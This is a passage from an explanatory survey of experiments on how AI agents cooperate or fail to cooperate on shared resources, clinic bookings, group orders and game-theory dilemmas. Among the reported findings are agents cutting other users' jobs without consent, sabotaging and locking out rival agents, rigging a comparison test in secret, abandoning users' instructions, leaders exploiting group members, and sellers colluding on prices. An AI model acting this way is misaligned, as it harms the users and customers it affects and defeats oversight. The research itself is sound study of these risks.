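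A smaller share of agents was active in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents in teams of four took at least one action during the night, compared with 10 percent in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 percent. Jobs on the cluster start automatically, so an agent that does nothing leaves its user's jobs running, to the detriment of everyone else. This fits Olson's prediction that members of large groups will free-ride, but an idle agent may also be waiting for someone else to decide, and its inactivity alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

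Some agents cut other people's jobs instead. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank them without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because somebody had to make cuts, though the users whose jobs were cut might not consider those runs better. Sonnet 5 labelled which cuts lacked consent, and the researchers did not check its labels against human judgement.

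One repair was to add a lead, an extra agent without jobs of its own that directs the others. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it just gave advice. Teams with either kind of lead beat teams without one at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value per token used, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator.

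That last comparison favours the lead. Every lead was told to spend the budget where it did the most good per token and not to aim for equal shares, but the coordinator's request ended with "Do your best for everyone". The score counts only the total value of finished jobs, so a coordinator that tried to give each user something would lose points. The other agents were also told to accept the lead's decisions. Adding a lead therefore settled who decides and also removed each agent's duty to insist on its own user's interests.

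The merge queue helps separate these effects. In one scenario, four program changes need 130 minutes of testing on a single machine, but only 105 minutes remain, so one change has to wait for the next release. Teams with messages achieved 81 percent of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78 percent with Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 92 and 93 percent, respectively. Among pairs of changes that a team merged, the more important one went first in 19 to 49 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for a random order.

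Teams reached 97 percent when all agents knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead announced at the start that the last change would be dropped. Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead once they knew the order. So did Sonnet 5 teams when their instructions also said to drop the last change. The Opus agents therefore seem mainly to have needed to know the order, whereas the Sonnet agents may also have needed a rule about who gives way. These repairs had only five runs per scenario, so small differences between them mean little.

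### Urgent patients and scattered facts

In the clinic, urgent patients call during the morning, and each has an agent. The calendar is full, so booking an urgent patient means moving a routine appointment. A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. In half of the scenarios, each patient gives all the facts about the urgency in one call, while in the other half the same kind of facts arrive over two to five calls.

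| Model | Facts together: team | Facts together: coordinator | Facts scattered: team | Facts scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 83% | 70% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 89% | 45% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 97% | 57% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90% | 90% | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 83% | 92% | 68% | 76% |

When the facts are brought together, the gap between teams and coordinators nearly vanishes for three of the models, as it should if scattered facts alone made the teams worse. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it shrinks from 36 percentage points to 4. It hardly changes with Opus 5 and Qwen, so those teams must have had another problem. Scattered facts are also hard for a single agent. Sonnet 5's coordinator fell from 89 to 60 percent when the facts were scattered, although every call came to the same agent.

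Messages did not always help in the clinic. Across both kinds of scenario, silent teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for teams with messaging. For Qwen, the figures were 81 and 77 percent, and for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, silent teams did at least as well as teams with messaging. Agents in silent teams could still read and write shared patient notes, which may serve much of the same purpose as messages without distracting agents who aren't involved in the case.

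Only GPT-5.6 Terra did worse in silence, by 63 to 67 percent, and a technical problem could explain most of that difference. Its silent agents often gave several empty replies in a row, and the software then shut them down. In the scattered scenarios, 6 percent of urgent patients called back after this, got no answer and did not receive a slot in time.

In 80 percent of the scattered cases where Opus 5 teams failed the patient, some agent eventually had every relevant fact, and in 57 percent the agent dealing with the patient had them all when it last acted. That agent often booked the patient for a later day rather than move a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer something else, such as a place on a waiting list. At least one agent had all the facts at some point in only 47 percent of their failed scattered cases, so missing information was a bigger problem for them than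 for Opus 5 agents.

The most successful repair was to instruct agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit instead of an alternative, act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, such as a relative, and make the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than those of the coordinators, which worked without these instructions.

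Paliskara and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, all of which included the same-day visit rule. The sets worked equally well for Opus 5, so that rule was probably what mattered. Sonnet 5 reached 92 percent with the instruction to act on what other callers say, and 83 percent when a different instruction replaced it. Sonnet's teams thus had some trouble using scattered facts, while Opus's teams mostly needed to know whether they were allowed to inconvenience another patient. That question is about the clinic's rules and doesn't fit neatly under incentives, expectations or private information.

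### A request that arrives after the order

The personal assistants arrange something for a group, such as a food order with a spending limit. In each scenario, one user makes a special request, for example to have only a side dish or eat early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams with messages, and teams without messages rarely honoured it.

In 94 to 99 percent of the teams that completed an order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had seen the message when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, because it could order while messages were still waiting to be read. Teams honored the request in 56 to 68 percent of cases when the agent had seen it, and in 19 to 36 percent when it hadn't.

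To test repairs, the researchers repeated runs in which Claude teams had failed:

| Change in the repeated run | Opus 5 keeps the request | Sonnet 5 keeps the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 30% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47% | 29% |
| The agent must read its messages before ordering | 73% | 62% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 79% | 72% |

The first row shows that many failed runs succeed on a second try without any repair. The lead made no difference compared with a second try alone. The forced reading added roughly 30 percentage points without changing anyone's goals, which suggests that ordering too early caused many of the failures.

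It did not cause all of them. In about two-thirds or more of team runs, at least one agent changed the order against the user's request. In over half of the Claude team runs, an agent also made a claim about a person that its information did not support, as judged by Claude Opus 5. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that either behavior lowered the results.

### What a coordinator removes

Replacing a team with a coordinator removes two possible causes of the loss at once. A coordinator has no single user to favour. It also has everything the users have said and doesn't have to guess what other agents will do. Comparing teams with coordinators therefore can't show how much of the loss comes from separate interests.

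Other experiments show that agents with the same aim can fail because each knows different facts. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents shared the aim of choosing the better of two options, such as two job candidates. The decisive facts were scattered among the members, as in experiments with human committees. Groups of most Claude models chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of runs, while groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, did so in about 85 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Similarly, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

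A cleaner test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could show each agent on the cluster all four users' requests while keeping it responsible only for its own user. Separately, they could show each agent only its own user's requests but tell it to serve the whole group. Scattered knowledge would be the main cause if the first change closed most of the gap, and separate interests would be the main cause if only the second did.

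### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents' interests were truly incompatible. Three copies of a Claude model had instructions to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work, hide their own programs and lock each other out of the machine. In 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5, all three agents agreed to a truce. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

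Despite Mythos 5's high rate, one agent in some of its runs first won by force, then reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

The agents' situation resembles the game of chicken, since each wants the others to give way and all lose if nobody does. Part of the conflict came from missing information. Agents that mistook the interference for hostility fought back, while those that recognised it as the result of conflicting instructions could apologise, clean up and ask a person to decide. Their goals were still incompatible, but they could see that fighting was pointless.

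Some Mythos 5 groups settled the conflict themselves by agreeing to compare the speed of the three versions. In one case, the agent working in the language Rust privately looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, though those users might have preferred to be told first.

### People and agents in the same group

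In many groups, people will share a resource directly with agents. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated groups of five in which agents replace some of the players. Each member contributes 1 or nothing, and the total is multiplied by *r* and divided equally among all five. A contribution therefore returns *r*/5 to the player who makes it, and a selfish player contributes only if *r* is at least 5, although the group gains whenever *r* is above 1. Over thousands of generations, strategies that earn more become more common. Hintze and Adami compared three rules for the agents:

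| Rule | What the players come to do | *r* at which players contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Agents must always contribute | The same as without agents | 5 |
| Each player decides what the agents around him do | Make the agents contribute but withhold their own money | 5 |
| Agents copy the player | Contribute at much lower returns | 5 ÷ (1 + number of agents) |

With two copying agents, a player who contributes brings in 3 units instead of 1 and gets back 3*r*/5, so contributing becomes worthwhile once *r* reaches about 1.7. Copying works as a form of reciprocity and changes the player's incentives. Agents that always contribute don't change them, because a player receives his share of their money whatever he does.

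Under the second rule, unlike in ordinary delegation, the agents pay for their own contributions, so the player benefits from them at no cost. Hintze and Adami compare this to programming a self-driving car to let you merge, which delays the car but not you. If a player had to pay for his agents' contributions, he would make them withhold too whenever *r* was below 5.

The copying rule is also simpler in the model than it would be in practice, because each game counts only one player's earnings and all agents copy that player. Suppose instead that a group has three people and two agents, and each agent contributes the average of what the people give. One person's contribution then raises the agents' total by only 2/3 of that amount, and the person earns it back only if *r* is at least 3.

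*Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), a university announcement of the work, describes AI agents that override natural human greed, but the greed was also simulated and no people took part.

Experiments with people give a more hopeful picture of delegation. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups had to contribute enough to avert a shared loss, and they cooperated and succeeded more often when people let an agent play for them. This is possibly because people who choose an agent settle on a plan for the whole game and cannot hold back after a disappointing round. The benefit was smaller when people played alongside agents in mixed groups. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) found that people can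 program suitable agents for this kind of dilemma, though not exactly. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how the members behave, not on whether they are people or machines.

### Four ways to change the game

The repairs on the cluster and in the clinic relied on agents willing to follow rules for the group. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested mechanisms that should also work for selfish agents. They told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game in which an investor has to trust a partner to share the returns, and a game in which two sellers can each gain by slightly undercutting the other. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and when only one player defects,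 the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

When a game repeats, players have a reason to cooperate now so that cooperation continues in later rounds, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier. With these payoffs and an 80 percent chance of another round, cooperating until betrayed is worth the risk if the other player is at least 25 percent likely to do the same.

Under the reputation mechanism, players meet a new partner each round but can see what that partner did in recent rounds. A defector therefore risks retaliation from strangers. In a fuller version, players also see how the partner's earlier partners behaved, which helps them tell an unprovoked defection from a deserved punishment.

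A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, according to a published plan. It could cooperate for both players if both delegate, giving each 2, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates alone then does no worse than by defecting directly, so delegating is no riskier than defecting. This resembles Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with a copy of itself, but the players must trust the mediator to follow its plan.

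A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. Suppose both agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The lone defector now gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating is better by 1 whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice. If one player refuses to sign, the original game applies, so neither is worse off for having offered.

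Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the group voted on which proposal went forward. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts can make cooperation an equilibrium, and that repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too if further rounds are likely enough. But universal defection, with everyone rejecting any contract, remains an equilibrium, so in that sense the mechanisms turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

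In the table below, 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates. The second column shows the result of a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever models earn more.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
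| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the newer models defected every time. The mechanisms that worked better generally required less trust in other players. A player who accepts a sound contract or mediator loses nothing if the other player declines, while repetition requires some confidence in one partner and reputation requires confidence in a series of strangers. This fits the view that uncertainty about what others will do matters, even among agents instructed to be purely selfish. The difficulty of using a mechanism may also play a part, since GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate to a mediator when that was their best choice. Extra information about earlier partners also lowered cooperation, although in theory it should help.

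In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, imitation worked against cooperative agents in large groups. In the games run by Tewolde and colleagues, a good mechanism makes cooperative agents earn more, so imitation spreads them. But these games had only two or three players, and the researchers repeated each combination of models just three times.

Contracts sometimes divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 percent of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 percent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

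### Which explanation the repairs support

The incentive view predicts that agents with separate users will keep failing until somebody changes their payoffs. This was true in CoopEval, but in the clinic and meal-order experiments, a booking rule or a requirement to read the messages removed much of the loss without changing the payoffs. The results probably differ because Tewolde and colleagues asked their agents for as many points as possible, whereas the users in the other experiments described their needs, and some of them, like Omar and Rosa, offered to give way. An agent that follows such a request faithfully has little reason to free ride.

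For agents, though, an instruction can be both information and an incentive. The release manager's list showed agents which change mattered most, but it also implied that they should put the release before their own users. A user who cared only about his own change could tell his agent to ignore the list. Instructions are therefore a promising repair where one organisation controls all the agents, but a much less certain one where rival firms send their own.

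Appointing a lead should help when the problem is uncertainty about who will give way. It did help on the cluster, where somebody had to decide whose jobs to cut, but not with the meal orders, where the agent in charge had not read its messages. Anthropic also found little benefit from making one agent chief executive when groups of 10 to 80 agents built a computer game.

None of these experiments really tests whether private information does harm when people have a reason to lie. Omar openly told his agent that his checks were routine. If he learned that a coordinator or lead gives tokens to the most urgent jobs, he would have a reason to call his checks urgent next time, and everyone else would have the same reason to exaggerate. Paying agents to share facts, as in the experiment where a bonus nearly tripled o3's output, would not solve this, because an agent can pass on a false claim as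 easily as a true one. A contract could solve it if its payments made exaggeration expensive, but the results on bargaining with private values show that such contracts sometimes cost more than the members will pay.

### A centre with interests of its own

The coordinator on the cluster had no interests of its own. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) examines what happens if the agent leading a group can exploit its members. In the paper's model, the group splits a fixed cost equally, so each member pays less in a larger group. The leader loses when an exploited member leaves, because fewer members then share the cost, but this loss shrinks quickly as the group grows.

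Suppose a group splits a cost of 60 equally each round. If one of three members leaves, the leader's share rises from 20 to 30, but if one of ten leaves, it rises only from 6 to about 6.7. Suppose also that the leader can take 5 from a member in a round, that the member then has a 50 percent chance of noticing and leaving for good, and that each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. The leader then does better by staying honest in groups of up to seven and by exploiting a member in groups of eight or more. Members may stay in a large group despite the exploitation, because it can still cost them less than a small one.

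The model suggests that control should be divided among several centres that members can move between, which resembles Ostrom's principle that large systems need several layers of organisation. In simulations with 30 language-model agents, several centres formed, but they were unstable. Low fees attracted agents to the larger groups, where leaders began to exploit them. Members then left, and new groups formed. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna were about equally willing to lead, but Sol exploited members more often when both faced the same decisions.

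A trustworthy centre has other drawbacks. It must see everybody's requests, which patients or competing companies may not want, and one mistake by the centre affects the whole group. Forcing agents to read messages avoids these problems because each agent stays in charge of its own user's affairs.

### When the agents cooperate against others

Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could also help agents collude. For example, three shops could sign a contract requiring any shop that lowers a price to compensate the other two, which would discourage price cuts at their customers' expense. Someone who represents the people outside a contract therefore needs to check it.

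Agents may not need a contract to coordinate their prices. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message one another privately, they began to coordinate almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices exactly by reading the public listings, so banning private messages would not have protected customers.
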